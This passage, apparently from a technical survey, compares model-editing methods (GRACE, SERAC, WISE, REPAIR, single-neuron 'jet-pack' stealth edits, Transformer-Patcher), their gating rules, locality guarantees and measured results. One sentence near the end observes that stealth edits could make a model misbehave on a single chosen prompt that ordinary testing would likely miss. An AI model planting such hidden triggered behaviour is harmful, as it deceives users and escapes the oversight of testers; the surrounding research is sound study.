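The T5 result is the strongest evidence for expansion. The 137 entries contain only 0.35% as many numbers as the model has parameters. The test was well suited to sharing entries, though, because the 1,000 edits were five phrasings each of 200 questions. On the same stream, continued fine-tuning had a retention score of 0.56 on the original data and 0.82 on the edits. Periodic retraining on all past edits scored 0.99 on the edits but only 0.27 on the original data.

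For BERT, accuracy on the original test data fell by 18 points. A closed gate can't change an answer, so all of these losses must come from documents inside a ball. GRACE still had the best average of the two scores among the methods tested. With GPT2-XL, nearly every edit needed its own key because each corrected sentence was unique. After the same sequence of edits, ROME had a perplexity of 30.28 on the original data and 103.82 on the edits.

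The codebook is also easy to inspect, and a developer can remove an edit by deleting its entry. In the line example, however, deleting the Oslo entry would not restore the edit at 1.5, because the first key would keep its reduced radius.

Searching the codebook made T5 1.32 times slower on average. The slowdown did not increase as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because a graphics processor compares a hidden state with all keys at once. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless list inference overhead and difficulty with large numbers of edits as weaknesses of editors that leave the weights unchanged.

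### Choosing the radius

A larger radius lets an edit reach more paraphrases but gives other prompts less protection. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on T5 using 1,000 questions, each phrased ten ways. They used half of the phrasings for editing and held out the rest, then made 3,000 edits at several initial radii and in several blocks of the network.

An initial radius of 0.1 gave the best retention on the original data, but the codebook was large and fewer of the held-back phrasings got the new answer. A radius of 3.0 produced a smaller codebook and better generalization. Among the layers tested, blocks 2 and 4 combined good retention with good generalization, while block 6 did not generalize at all when the radii were small. This is probably because some layers place questions with the same meaning closer together than others do.

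They also recorded which held-back questions landed in a ball. At a radius of 0.1, a sequence of 1,000 inputs produced 547 keys, and about 60% of the held-back questions landed in a ball and usually got the right answer. On this model, a value therefore tends to work for the paraphrases it reaches, and most failures to generalize occur because a paraphrase falls outside every ball. At larger radii, the balls contained more held-back questions than there were phrasings of the edited question, so they also contained other questions.

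There may be no radius that suits every model. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) found that models that answer questions about medical images give unrelated cases hidden states that point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. If all hidden states had length 1, two typical cases would be about 0.63 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular ones. A radius large enough to cover a paraphrase of an edited question can then easily cover a question about a different disease.

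Models also differed in how tightly their hidden states cluster. Zhu and colleagues showed the consequences with BalancEdit, a relative of GRACE that sets each radius separately. It uses the distances from the edit to a rephrased version and to a black image, weighted against each other by a single parameter. A radius that was too small left the editor with many keys that rarely acted, while one that was too large caused entries to merge, mix different concepts and interfere with each other. The best setting for one model was far from the best for another.

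### Later evaluations

More recent tests confirm that GRACE is reliable on the exact prompt that someone edited. They are much less favourable about its reach. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) includes scores for single edits to GPT2-XL on three datasets, and for the unedited model on the same paraphrases:

| Dataset | GRACE, edited prompt | GRACE, unrelated prompts | Paraphrases: unedited model | Paraphrases: GRACE | Paraphrases: ROME |
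|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.57 | 98.59 | 3.42 | 3.77 | 46.71 |
| zsRE | 99.11 | 99.80 | 27.41 | 27.52 | 85.49 |
| UniEdit | 99.64 | 98.75 | 27.53 | 46.58 | 58.16 |

On the first two datasets, GRACE's paraphrase scores are almost the same as the unedited model's, probably because nearly all the paraphrases fell outside the radius and the original model answered them. In this setting GRACE was almost a lookup table with a very small tolerance. A wider radius might have helped, but it might also have changed the answers to some unrelated prompts.

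Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked whether such scores predict success in ordinary use. They edited three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3) and tested them in two ways. The usual test gives the model the edited prompt alone, feeds in the right answer's earlier tokens while checking the later ones, and stops at the length of the right answer. The stricter test adds an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops by itself, and uses a second language model to judge the answer. GRACE scored between 0.983 and 1.000 on the usual test, and between 0.008 and 0.036 on the stricter one.

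To find the cause, they varied these conditions one at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3. Two changes explain most of GRACE's fall:

- Adding the instruction lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.412 even with the rest of the usual test unchanged. When the model had to generate the answer itself, the score was 0.036. The template places the question between an instruction and a cue for the answer, so the last token of the prompt is no longer the one whose hidden state GRACE stored.
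- Without the instruction, the judge accepted 99.2% of answers cut to the right length but only 30.1% when the model decided where to stop. The edited model often gave the right answer and carried on with repetition or false statements.

The second problem affected every editor in the test, and ROME scored only 47.8% under the same conditions. The first problem was far worse for GRACE than for the other editors. Adding the instruction lowered ROME's score only from 0.985 to 0.930.

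GRACE kept its advantage on unrelated questions after 1,000 consecutive edits. Its locality scores were between 0.996 and 1.000 on all three models, while models edited with ROME and MEMIT had lost almost all of their original behaviour. GRACE's own edits did not last as well. On QAEdit, a new dataset of everyday questions, it scored between 0.368 and 0.416 on the usual test after the sequence, compared with at least 0.983 for single edits.

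The printed algorithm doesn't readily explain a loss this large, because most of the 1,000 questions have different answers and should have received their own keys. Yang and colleagues did not trace the cause. One possibility is that repeated splitting among crowded keys leaves radii so small that a rounding error in the computed distance closes the gate even for the exact prompt. Implementations need to be tested for whether edits persist, even where the rules appear to guarantee it.

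Measured locality also changes when the test questions are closely related to the edit. Yang and colleagues chose unrelated questions at random, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked other questions about the same images or the same question about other images. Zhu and colleagues also wrote their own test code and tuned each editor's settings. After sequential edits to four medical models, GRACE gave the corrected answer to the edited question in 33% to 54% of cases. It preserved 33% to 67% of previously correct answers to other questions about the same image. For images showing several findings, it preserved 1% to 15% of previously correct answers about the other findings. BalancEdit did better on most of these measures but also did poorly on images with several findings.

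GRACE's sharp cutoff is still useful when the alternative is to let the weights drift with each edit. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) tested successive edits on three code-writing models. MEMIT left all three unable to produce any code that compiled, and only GRACE and a constrained form of fine-tuning consistently avoided complete collapse. With single edits, GRACE stayed close to the original model's performance on unrelated programming problems, but editors in general did worse on new problems that used the edited programming interface. Hartvigsen and colleagues had themselves noted a related limitation, that GRACE corrects each behaviour in isolation and leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged.

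## Edits chosen by retrieval and a learned classifier: SERAC

GRACE's gate compares hidden states inside the model. SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model) instead applies its gate to the prompt text before it reaches the model. It needs no access to the base model's weights or hidden states, so it could also wrap a model available only as an online service.

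### The routing rule

SERAC has three components:

- The edit memory stores each edit as text, at about 3 KB per edit. An edit can be a prompt with its answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome", or a description of the desired behaviour, such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative".
- The scope classifier $g(z, x)$ estimates the probability that prompt $x$ falls within the scope of edit $z$.
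- The counterfactual model $h(z, x)$ takes the edit and the prompt together and generates the answer that would be right if the edit were true.

For each new prompt, SERAC scores every stored edit and keeps the one with the highest score, $z_{i^*}$. The output is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

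where $f$ is the original model.

Mitchell and colleagues built two kinds of classifier. The cross-attention classifier processes the edit and the prompt together, which takes more computation. The other converts each into a single vector, called an embedding, and uses the negative squared distance between the vectors as the logarithm of the probability. Taken literally, this opens the gate when $e^{-d^2} \ge 0.5$, so the distance $d$ must be at most about 0.83. The gate is then a ball, as in GRACE, but with the same radius for every edit.

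In GRACE, an edited prompt is at distance zero from its own key. A SERAC edit of the prompt-and-answer kind includes the answer, so its embedding differs from that of the bare prompt. The routing rule therefore doesn't guarantee that even the exact edited prompt will be sent to the counterfactual model, although running the prompt once will show whether it is.

### What the classifier has to learn from

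Unlike GRACE, SERAC requires a training set of edits, each with in-scope prompts, their correct answers and out-of-scope prompts. In-scope prompts can come from automatic rephrasing, for example by translating a question into another language and back. Out-of-scope prompts that closely resemble the edit come from a search for similar sentences. The classifier learns to separate the two groups by minimising the average of

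$$-\log g(z, x_{in}) - \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{out})\big)$$

The counterfactual model trains separately, on in-scope prompts only.

The training set therefore determines what counts as in scope for an edit. If it contains rephrasings but no implied facts, the classifier is not trained to apply an edit about the Eiffel Tower's location to a question about which country the tower is in.

### Results

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on four tasks:

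- QA uses zsRE questions, their rephrasings and random unrelated questions.
- QA-hard adds implied facts, true-or-false questions and close neighbours. After an edit about the ship USS Lawrence, for example, a neighbouring question asks about USS Sumner.
- FC (fact-checking) uses sentences from Wikipedia revisions as edits to a model that judges whether claims are true.
- ConvSent changes a chatbot's opinion of one topic and checks that its replies on other topics stay the same.

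They applied five edits at once in ConvSent and ten in the other tasks. The largest base model, T5-large, has 770 million parameters. The table compares SERAC with two simpler systems. One is a lookup cache that returns the stored answer whenever a prompt's average hidden state is close enough to that of an edited prompt. The other keeps SERAC's classifier but gives the retrieved edit to the base model instead of a counterfactual model. Each cell shows edit success, then drawdown.

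| Task | SERAC | Lookup cache | Classifier with base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.986, 0.009 | 0.944, 0.051 | 0.487, 0.030 |
| QA-hard | 0.913, 0.028 | 0.515, 0.132 | 0.278, 0.027 |
| FC | 0.877, 0.051 | 0.565, 0.01 | 0.627, 0.01 |
| ConvSent | 0.991, 0 | Not applicable | 0.506, 0 |

The base models often failed to use the right edit even after it was retrieved. SERAC's success barely declined when the number of QA edits rose to 75.

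Most of the remaining errors come from the classifier. On QA-hard, it classified 98.5% of the simple rephrasings as in scope but only 85.5% of the harder in-scope prompts, although the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those harder prompts correctly. It classified 96.7% of the close neighbours as out of scope, but on FC it did so for only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims. Many of these texts differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths, and a single vector may not capture that difference. Switching from the embedding classifier to cross-attention, with the same underlying network, reduced drawdown on FC from 0.247 to 0.074.

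Hartvigsen and colleagues built DEFER, a simplified version of SERAC, as a baseline for GRACE, and these figures do not apply to it. Its second model is a single linear layer, which trains together with the classifier during editing. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) groups SERAC and DEFER in its comparison of methods but tests only DEFER. DEFER's success after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B was 0.03, which is weak evidence of how a SERAC editor with a proper training set would perform.

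### The conditional guarantee

If the classifier scores every stored edit below 0.5 for a prompt, SERAC returns the original model's output. This follows from the routing rule, so it holds for any base model and any untested prompt, however well the classifier is trained. SERAC routes the prompt before generating any text, so the guarantee covers the whole answer, whereas GRACE's gate has to stay closed at every token to leave the answer unchanged. In a conversation, SERAC must route again at each turn because the input has changed.

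SERAC also guarantees that making edits one at a time produces the same model as making them all at once, because it only appends them to a list, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. They do not discuss the drawback that newer edits get no priority over older ones. If a user stores an edit naming a new prime minister and later stores another naming the successor, the classifier may give the older edit a higher score. The model then keeps naming the previous prime minister until someone deletes that entry.

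Adding an edit can raise a prompt's highest score but never lower it. Once the gate opens for a prompt, it therefore stays open, which prevents a corrected prompt from reverting to the original model's answer. Such a reversal can happen in GRACE. The set of prompts that keep their original answers can only shrink as the memory grows. A new edit with a higher score can also replace the one a prompt needs.

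### Why this is weaker than a patch

REASSURE defines a patch's region by inequalities and fixes the output there with a linear program. SERAC has no counterpart to either step.

SERAC's region is the set of prompts that a trained network scores at 0.5 or more. Anyone can test a particular prompt, but no formula shows whether the region contains, for example, any question about the Louvre. The embedding classifier's ball can be described exactly only in terms of embeddings, and the trained network determines which sentences fall inside it.

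Inside the region, the answer comes from another unverified model. This is especially risky if the gate opens by mistake, because the counterfactual model is often much smaller than the original. In the QA experiments it was T5-small, which correctly answered 12.3% of easy out-of-scope questions and 4.2% of hard ones. If the Louvre prompt opened the gate, SERAC would probably answer it incorrectly. ROME slightly shifts the hidden states of almost every prompt, whereas SERAC leaves most prompts untouched and replaces the whole answer for the rest.

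### What could be proved about the gate

The simplest provable gate is a lookup table, which is sound and local but opens only when a prompt exactly matches a stored one. Hand-written rules that override a model's predictions work the same way, and Mazzia and colleagues describe them as fully localized but not robust to paraphrase. A developer can add paraphrases to the table, but the gate then opens only for those additional prompts.

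The lookup cache in the SERAC experiments provably returns the stored answer for every prompt whose hidden state falls inside a given ball, because no second model is involved. But its edit success on QA-hard was 0.515. That test includes implied facts and true-or-false questions, which need answers other than the stored one.

Another option is to keep the classifier and prove that its decision is robust, meaning that it stays the same for every prompt in a defined set. The SERAC paper contains no such proof, so the following argument is inferred from the routing rule. Suppose each of ten words in the Louvre prompt can take any of three forms, which gives a set of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ prompts. If the classifier keeps the gate closed for all of them, the conditional guarantee extends to the whole set without running the base model. In the QA experiments, SERAC took 92 milliseconds for an out-of-scope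 prompt and the base model alone took 87, so the classifier accounts for about 5 milliseconds. Running the classifier on every prompt in the set would therefore take about five minutes, while running the base model once on each would take almost an hour and a half.

For larger sets, a verifier would have to compute bounds, as DeepPoly does for image classifiers. The embedding version would make the bounds easier to reuse, because checking each later edit would take only one distance calculation. If a verifier shows that every prompt in a set has an embedding within distance $r$ of some point, an edit whose embedding is more than $r + 0.83$ from that point can't open the gate for any of them.

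Proving that the gate opens for the right prompts is harder, because robustness to small changes in wording is a different property from generalization to prompts with the same meaning. The Louvre prompt is two word changes from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", counting insertions, deletions and replacements. The paraphrase "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?" is seven changes away. Any set that includes all prompts within seven changes of the edited one therefore includes the Louvre prompt, and a robustness proof over that set would prove that the edit spreads to a prompt it should not affect.

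The table applies these options to the running example.

| Prompt | Exact match, stored answer | Robustness proof for small word changes | SERAC without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Rome, by construction | The gate opens; the answer needs a run | Probably Rome; one run settles it |
| Paraphrase | Paris, so the edit fails | Not covered | Probably Rome |
| Louvre | Paris, by construction | Paris, if a separate proof shows that the gate stays closed | Probably Paris, and certainly if the gate is closed |
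| The tower's country | France | Not covered | Italy, if the gate opens and the second model makes the inference |

In the third column, proving that the gate opens is only half the work, because the counterfactual model's answers need their own check.

### WISE and gates based on activations

WISE returns to a gate inside the model. It copies the matrix $W_{out}$ of one feed-forward block, usually in a middle-to-late layer, and makes all edits to the copy, which Wang and colleagues call the side memory. If $W'$ is the edited copy and $k$ the vector that enters the matrix, the block's output is

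$$\begin{cases} W'k & \text{if } \|(W' - W_{out})k\| > \epsilon \\ W_{out}k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate measures how far the edited matrix would move the block's output from the original, and applies the edited matrix only if the move is large. This is like putting a threshold on ROME's share. In the two-entry example with an identity covariance, suppose the edit shifts the output for the key (1, 1) by 10, and the threshold is 8. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would shift by 5, so the gate stays closed and they keep their original outputs exactly. The keys (2, 2) and (-1, -1) would shift by 20 and 10, so the gate opens for both. The region of keys where the gate opens is easy to describe, but unlike GRACE's balls it has no outer limit.

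Training has to create the gap between edited and unrelated prompts. WISE adds a penalty to the editing loss if an unrelated prompt's shift is above 5, an edited prompt's shift is below 20, or the difference between the two is less than 10. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the smallest shift recorded for any edit. As printed, the rule opens the gate only for shifts strictly above $\epsilon$, so the edit that sets the threshold doesn't activate the side memory. Merging several edited copies into one changes $W'$ and therefore every shift, so the threshold is reliable only if recomputed for all edits after the merge.

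When the gate is closed at every token, the model's output is provably the same as the original model's. WISE trains groups of edits on random subsets of the copied weights, and the paper's only theorem gives the expected overlap between subsets. If each subset contains 20% of the weights, two subsets share 4% of the weights on average. This helps to explain why merging them causes limited conflict, but it doesn't establish which prompts open the gate or what the model then answers.

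Wang and colleagues support those claims with measurements. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE had an edit success of 0.77, a paraphrase score of 0.72 and a locality score of 1.00. GRACE scored 0.93, 0.08 and 1.00 on the same measures. Without the penalty that trains the gate, WISE's locality fell to 0.72, although its edit success rose to 0.84. The locality test was easy. In the printed example, the edit is about the continent of Berkner Island, and the unrelated question is about who gets the golden boot in a tie. The test has no equivalent of the Louvre prompt. The 1.00 is also a rounded score on a sample.

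WISE can also keep several side memories and use the one with the largest shift. After 3,000 edits, its three scores averaged 0.73, compared with 0.82 when the researchers always supplied the right memory. Choosing the wrong memory is therefore a substantial source of error, as choosing the wrong edit can be in SERAC.

### REPAIR and its "locality guards"

*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gate with several side memories. It also groups similar edits for training, tests each edit after making it, and gives more weight to memories with a low training loss when it merges them. If too many edits fail, it deletes the memory with the highest error rate and retrains on the failed edits. As printed, this procedure doesn't retrain on the successful edits in the deleted memory, so it can lose them.

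The abstract claims "strong locality guards", and the introduction describes checks on locality before merging, but the printed algorithm contains no such check. After each edit it tests only the edited prompt, so protection for other prompts comes from the gate and the loss that trains it.

The description of the merge is also inconsistent. The merged result goes to the side memory in the main text but is added to the original matrix in the pseudocode. If the pseudocode is correct, the model would no longer return its original output when the gate is closed, and REPAIR would lose the one guarantee that this family of editors shares.

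| Editor | What opens the gate | Where the region has an exact description | Original output when the gate is closed? | Output when it is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identical text | Prompts | Proved | Proved, the stored answer |
| GRACE | Distance to the nearest key | Hidden states | Proved | Measured |
| SERAC | Score from a trained classifier | Embeddings, in the cheaper version | Proved | Measured |
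| WISE | Size of the shift in one block's output | Keys of one block | Proved | Measured |
| REPAIR | Size of the shift in one block's output | Keys of one block | Proved only if merging leaves the original matrix alone | Measured |

REPAIR has more theorems than WISE, but they are about training. One shows that random subsets reduce the expected conflict between updates. Another shows that a memory's error rate falls below the deletion threshold after a finite number of retraining rounds, assuming that each round lowers the rate by at least a fixed amount. For example, if the rate starts at 0.30, the threshold is 0.10 and each round removes at least 0.05, four rounds are enough. A developer would want to know whether retraining does lower the rate by that much each round, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

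The measured locality is lower than the abstract suggests. After 1,000 edits, REPAIR scored 0.89 on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.67 on Qwen2.5-7B, so about a third of the unrelated test prompts got a different answer on Qwen2.5-7B. WISE scored 0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 on LLaMA-3-8B, far below the 1.00 that the WISE paper reported for LLaMA-2-7B. A locality score measured on one model evidently doesn't carry over to another.

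The comparisons with other editors also need independent confirmation. REPAIR's scores for DEFER on LLaMA-3-8B after 30 edits are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in the WISE paper for LLaMA-2-7B after 10 edits. The scores after 1 edit and after 1,000 edits also match.

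## How often an edit acts on the wrong prompt

GRACE, SERAC and WISE return the original model's output whenever their gate is closed, so the protection they give depends on how often the gate opens for prompts the edit was not meant to affect.

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set $S$. If $N$ is the original model and $N'$ the edited one, then

$$N'(x) = N(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S$$

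A probabilistic guarantee covers a random input from a stated distribution $D$:

$$P_{x \sim D}\big[N'(x) \neq N(x)\big] \le p$$

REASSURE's locality theorem is a worst-case guarantee. A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions without identifying them. With $p$ at 0.1%, a service that answers a million prompts a day could give a thousand altered answers daily, and a user who repeated one of those prompts would get the altered answer again.

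Testing alone cannot produce a worst-case guarantee for a continuous set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves this by showing that, for any finite list of test inputs, three extra neurons can add a spike to a network's output that lies between two of them and is exactly zero at every tested input. The spike can be arbitrarily narrow, so random tests will usually miss it too.

### One neuron as a gate

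Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, study the smallest possible gate, a single neuron. They add a jet-pack block to the model, usually about halfway through its layers. It computes

$$J(x) = x + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\rho(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\|x - \mu\|}$$

Here $x$ is a hidden state, and $\mu$ is the average hidden state of 500 prompts from Wikipedia. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by the length of the result puts every hidden state on a sphere of radius 1. Each edit has one row of $W_1$, which detects the edited prompt, and one column of $W_2$, which holds the correction. Gradient descent finds the correction, as in GRACE.

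If $\tau$ is the normalised hidden state at the last token of the edited prompt, the detector computes

$$f(x) = \alpha\big(\langle \rho(x), \tau\rangle - 1 + \theta\big)$$

The brackets $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ denote the inner product, $\theta$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The ReLU outputs zero if $f(x)$ is negative. If every detector is negative, the block returns $x$ exactly, so the jet-pack has the same closed-gate guarantee as GRACE.

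The gate opens when $\langle \rho(x), \tau\rangle > 1 - \theta$. For two vectors of length 1, $\|\rho(x) - \tau\|^2 = 2 - 2\langle \rho(x), \tau\rangle$, so this is the same as

$$\|\rho(x) - \tau\| < \sqrt{2\theta}$$

This is GRACE's radius rule, applied to normalised hidden states. Sutton and colleagues use a threshold of 0.005, which gives a radius of 0.1. They conclude that GRACE is a variant of their block and that their theory also applies to it.

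The equivalence depends on normalization. Suppose $\tau = (1, 0)$ and the block skips the normalization. The state (5, 5) then has an inner product of 5 with $\tau$ and opens the gate, although it is 6.4 from $\tau$. With normalization, the state becomes (0.71, 0.71), its inner product with $\tau$ is 0.71, and the gate stays closed. An unnormalized neuron responds to a whole half of the space, like the unbounded shares in ROME. Normalized states lie on a sphere, where the neuron responds only to a small cap around $\tau$. However, normalization discards length, so (5, 0) still opens the gate.

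GRACE and the jet-pack have equivalent gates but apply different corrections. GRACE returns the same stored value anywhere inside its ball, whereas the jet-pack's correction fades towards the edge. At a distance $d$ from $\tau$, this correction has $1 - (d/0.1)^2$ of its full strength, which is 75% at 0.05 and 19% at 0.09. The jet-pack's output therefore has no jump, but a prompt near the edge may receive too little correction to change its answer.

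A new edit adds a row and a column without changing the existing ones, so existing gates do not shrink, whereas GRACE's can. If two gates open for the same prompt, the block adds both corrections. An engineer can find such conflicts among the edited prompts by computing the inner product of every pair of rows.

### Transformer-Patcher

An earlier editor, *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), also uses one neuron as a gate, but trains it. It freezes the model and adds one neuron to the last feed-forward block for each wrong token. The neuron outputs $\mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)\,v_p$, where $q$ is the vector entering the block, $\mathrm{Act}$ is the block's activation function, and the key $k_p$, bias $b_p$ and value $v_p$ are all trained.

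Huang and colleagues define locality over all irrelevant inputs, but training uses a sample of 40,000 hidden states from earlier data, which they call memories. It penalises the neuron for the memories that activate it most. This penalty is the main reason the neuron stays inactive on irrelevant inputs. After about 140 question-answering edits, a 139-million-parameter BART model kept 99.6% of its original test accuracy with the penalty and 15.4% without it.

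In a longer run of 2,308 edits, the model kept 94.8% of its test accuracy and 97% of the earlier edits. The original model made 2,766 mistakes on the same data, so some neurons corrected mistakes that no one had edited yet, which means a gate that opens for other prompts isn't always a fault.

In a model that uses GELU, Transformer-Patcher does not guarantee that its added neuron outputs exactly zero on unrelated prompts. The penalty pushes the neuron's input below -3 for the memories, but GELU still returns about -0.004 at -3. For other prompts, the evidence that the neuron stays inactive is the measured accuracy.

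### A dimension that measures separation

Because the jet-pack's gate depends only on the edited prompt and a threshold, Sutton and colleagues can prove a theorem about how likely a random prompt is to land in the cap around $\tau$. Their result depends on how spread out the model's hidden states are.

The idea that one neuron can pick out one input from a very large set is older. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) proves that a neuron tuned to a new input, drawn uniformly at random from an $n$-dimensional ball, rejects all $M$ existing inputs in the ball with probability above $1 - \psi$ if $M < \psi(2\alpha)^n$. Here $\alpha$ sets how strict the neuron's threshold is. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.01$, the limit on $M$ is about 1,275 in 20 dimensions and about 21 trillion in 60. Hidden states are not uniform in a ball, so $n$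 can't simply be set to the width of a language model.

Sutton and colleagues replace the assumption with a measured quantity, the separability-based intrinsic dimension:

$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P_{x,y \sim D}\big[\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\big]$$

The less often two random hidden states fail to separate, the higher the intrinsic dimension. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, chose the scale so that a uniform distribution in a $d$-dimensional ball has dimension $d$ at $\delta = 0$. In one dimension, for example, $x$ and $y$ fail to separate when $\langle x - y, y\rangle \ge 0$, which requires $x$ to have the same sign as $y$ and to be at least as far from zero. This happens a quarter of the time, so the dimension is $-1 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$.

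The scale has a different meaning for points on a sphere. Two different points there never satisfy the condition at $\delta = 0$, which would make the dimension infinite, so the theorem uses a slightly negative $\delta$. At the value used below, a uniform distribution over the surface of an ordinary three-dimensional ball has a dimension of about 5.6. A dimension of 20 therefore measures how rarely two prompts come close, not the number of directions in which the hidden states vary.

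### The selectivity theorem

Theorem 2 of the paper applies to any fixed edited prompt and any threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If $D_\varphi$ is the distribution of normalised hidden states that the random prompts produce, then

$$P[\text{the edit fires}] \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + n(D_\varphi,\,\delta)\right)}, \qquad \delta = 2\theta(\theta - 2)$$

The proof is short:

1. Call the probability that a random prompt fires the edit $p$. Two independent prompts both fire it with probability $p^2$.
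2. If both fire it, both hidden states lie in the cap around $\tau$. At $\theta = 0.005$, every point of the cap is within 5.7 degrees of $\tau$, so the two states are within 11.5 degrees of each other.
3. Two states this close always satisfy $\langle x - y, y\rangle \ge \delta$, with $\delta = -0.01995$.
4. So $p^2$ is at most the probability that a random pair is this close, which is $2^{-(1+n)}$ by the definition of the dimension. Taking the square root gives the theorem.

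Sutton and colleagues call the bound worst-case. It is worst-case over the choice of edited prompt, since the proof does not depend on where $\tau$ is, but it is an average over the prompts that users type.

The square root can make the bound very loose. For the uniform distribution on the ordinary sphere, the cap covers 0.25% of the surface, but the theorem's bound on how often the edit fires is 10% of inputs. The bound is nearly exact if some of the prompts form a tight cluster, the rest are far apart and the edit lies inside the cluster.

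*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) bounds the false-positive rate of a detector whose direction is chosen at random. False positives are rarer when the hidden states vary in only a few main directions, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to all of them. An editor can't choose its direction at random, because its detector has to respond to a real prompt, whose hidden state lies among those of other prompts.

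### Working the numbers

The table applies the theorem at $\theta = 0.005$. The third column is the bound for one edit multiplied by 1,000, a union bound that holds however the edits overlap. The last column is the sample size at which one would expect to see a single pair of prompts close enough to count. This follows from the definition of the dimension, since $N$ prompts form about $N^2/2$ pairs.

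| Dimension | Bound for one edit | Bound for 1,000 edits | Prompts needed to expect one close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 0.57% | No information (5.7) | About 250 |
| 16.7 | 0.22% | No information (2.2) | About 650 |
| 20 | 0.069% | 0.69 | About 2,000 |
| 32.2 | 0.001% | 0.01 | About 140,000 |
| 60 | 0.000000066% | 0.00000066 | About 2 billion |

The first two rows use the dimensions that Sutton and colleagues measured at layer 18 of GPT-J, for GRACE's hidden states and for the jet-pack's. The jet-pack's centring raises the dimension and cuts the bound by more than half, but neither value gives a useful bound for 1,000 edits. Dimension 20 is roughly what their reported bound for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 implies. That bound is about 7 in 10,000 for a single edit, but for 1,000 edits it allows up to 69% of prompts to be affected. At dimension 60 the bounds would be negligible,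 about 7 in 10 billion for one edit.

Sutton and colleagues' sample is too small to establish a dimension of 60, or even the 32.2 needed to limit 1,000 edits to 1% of prompts. They estimated dimensions from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. The largest finite estimate this sample can give is 26.6, with a bound of 0.007%, which occurs when exactly one pair is close. If no pair is close, the formula returns an infinite dimension and a bound of zero.

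The pairs are also not independent. At dimension 20, a sample of 20,000 prompts should contain about 95 close pairs, but a single group of 14 nearly identical prompts produces 91. The estimate would then describe that one group, and a new sample without it could give a very different number. Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev (2019), in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis*, studied a related estimator and expect real datasets to contain many small clusters of this kind, which standard clustering methods may miss. The 2023 paper that introduced the dimension lists how to estimate it accurately from samples as an open question.

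If no two of the 20,000 sampled prompts are close, the proof still gives a statistical limit on how often each edit fires. Any two prompts that fire the same edit are close to each other, so at most one of the 20,000 can fire it. If an edit was fixed before the sampling and fired on more than 0.024% of prompts, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no close pair. The sample therefore supports an upper bound of about 2 in 10,000 on each edit's firing rate, but not one near 7 in 10 billion.

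### Measured rates

Sutton and colleagues also counted how often their detectors fired. They inserted 1,000 single edits from each of two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, at several depths in Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. In the early layers, the dimension was low and the bound was weak. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the dataset set off a detector. The threshold mattered as much as the layer, and at 0.05 instead of 0.005, the theorem's bound was about 10% or higher in most layers.

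Huang and colleagues had chosen the last layer for Transformer-Patcher, partly because paraphrases then received the new answer more often. A layer that is good for selectivity may not be the best one for generalization, which Sutton and colleagues did not measure. Each of their edits aims to change the model's response to a single prompt.

The largest test put 10,000 CounterFact edits into one jet-pack and counted a false positive if any of them fired. The last two columns give the theorem's bound for one edit.

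| Model and layer | Fired, Wikipedia prompts | Fired, other CounterFact prompts | Bound per edit, Wikipedia | Bound per edit, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 0 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.48% |

With all 10,000 edits in place, the measured rates of acting on the wrong prompt are about as low as the theorem's bound for a single edit. The union bound would have given values between 5 and 48, which are useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. At least 99.8% of the edits still worked with all of them in place, so the detectors rarely interfered with each other.

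In a test on Pile-10k, a collection of documents from many domains, 1,000 detectors in Llama 3 and in GPT-J fired at an average rate of zero. In Mamba, the average was 0.0155% per detector, so 1,000 detectors could together fire on up to 15.5% of the inputs if they rarely fired on the same ones.

The same precision could also help someone who wants a model to misbehave on one chosen prompt, since ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change.

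### Counting without a theory

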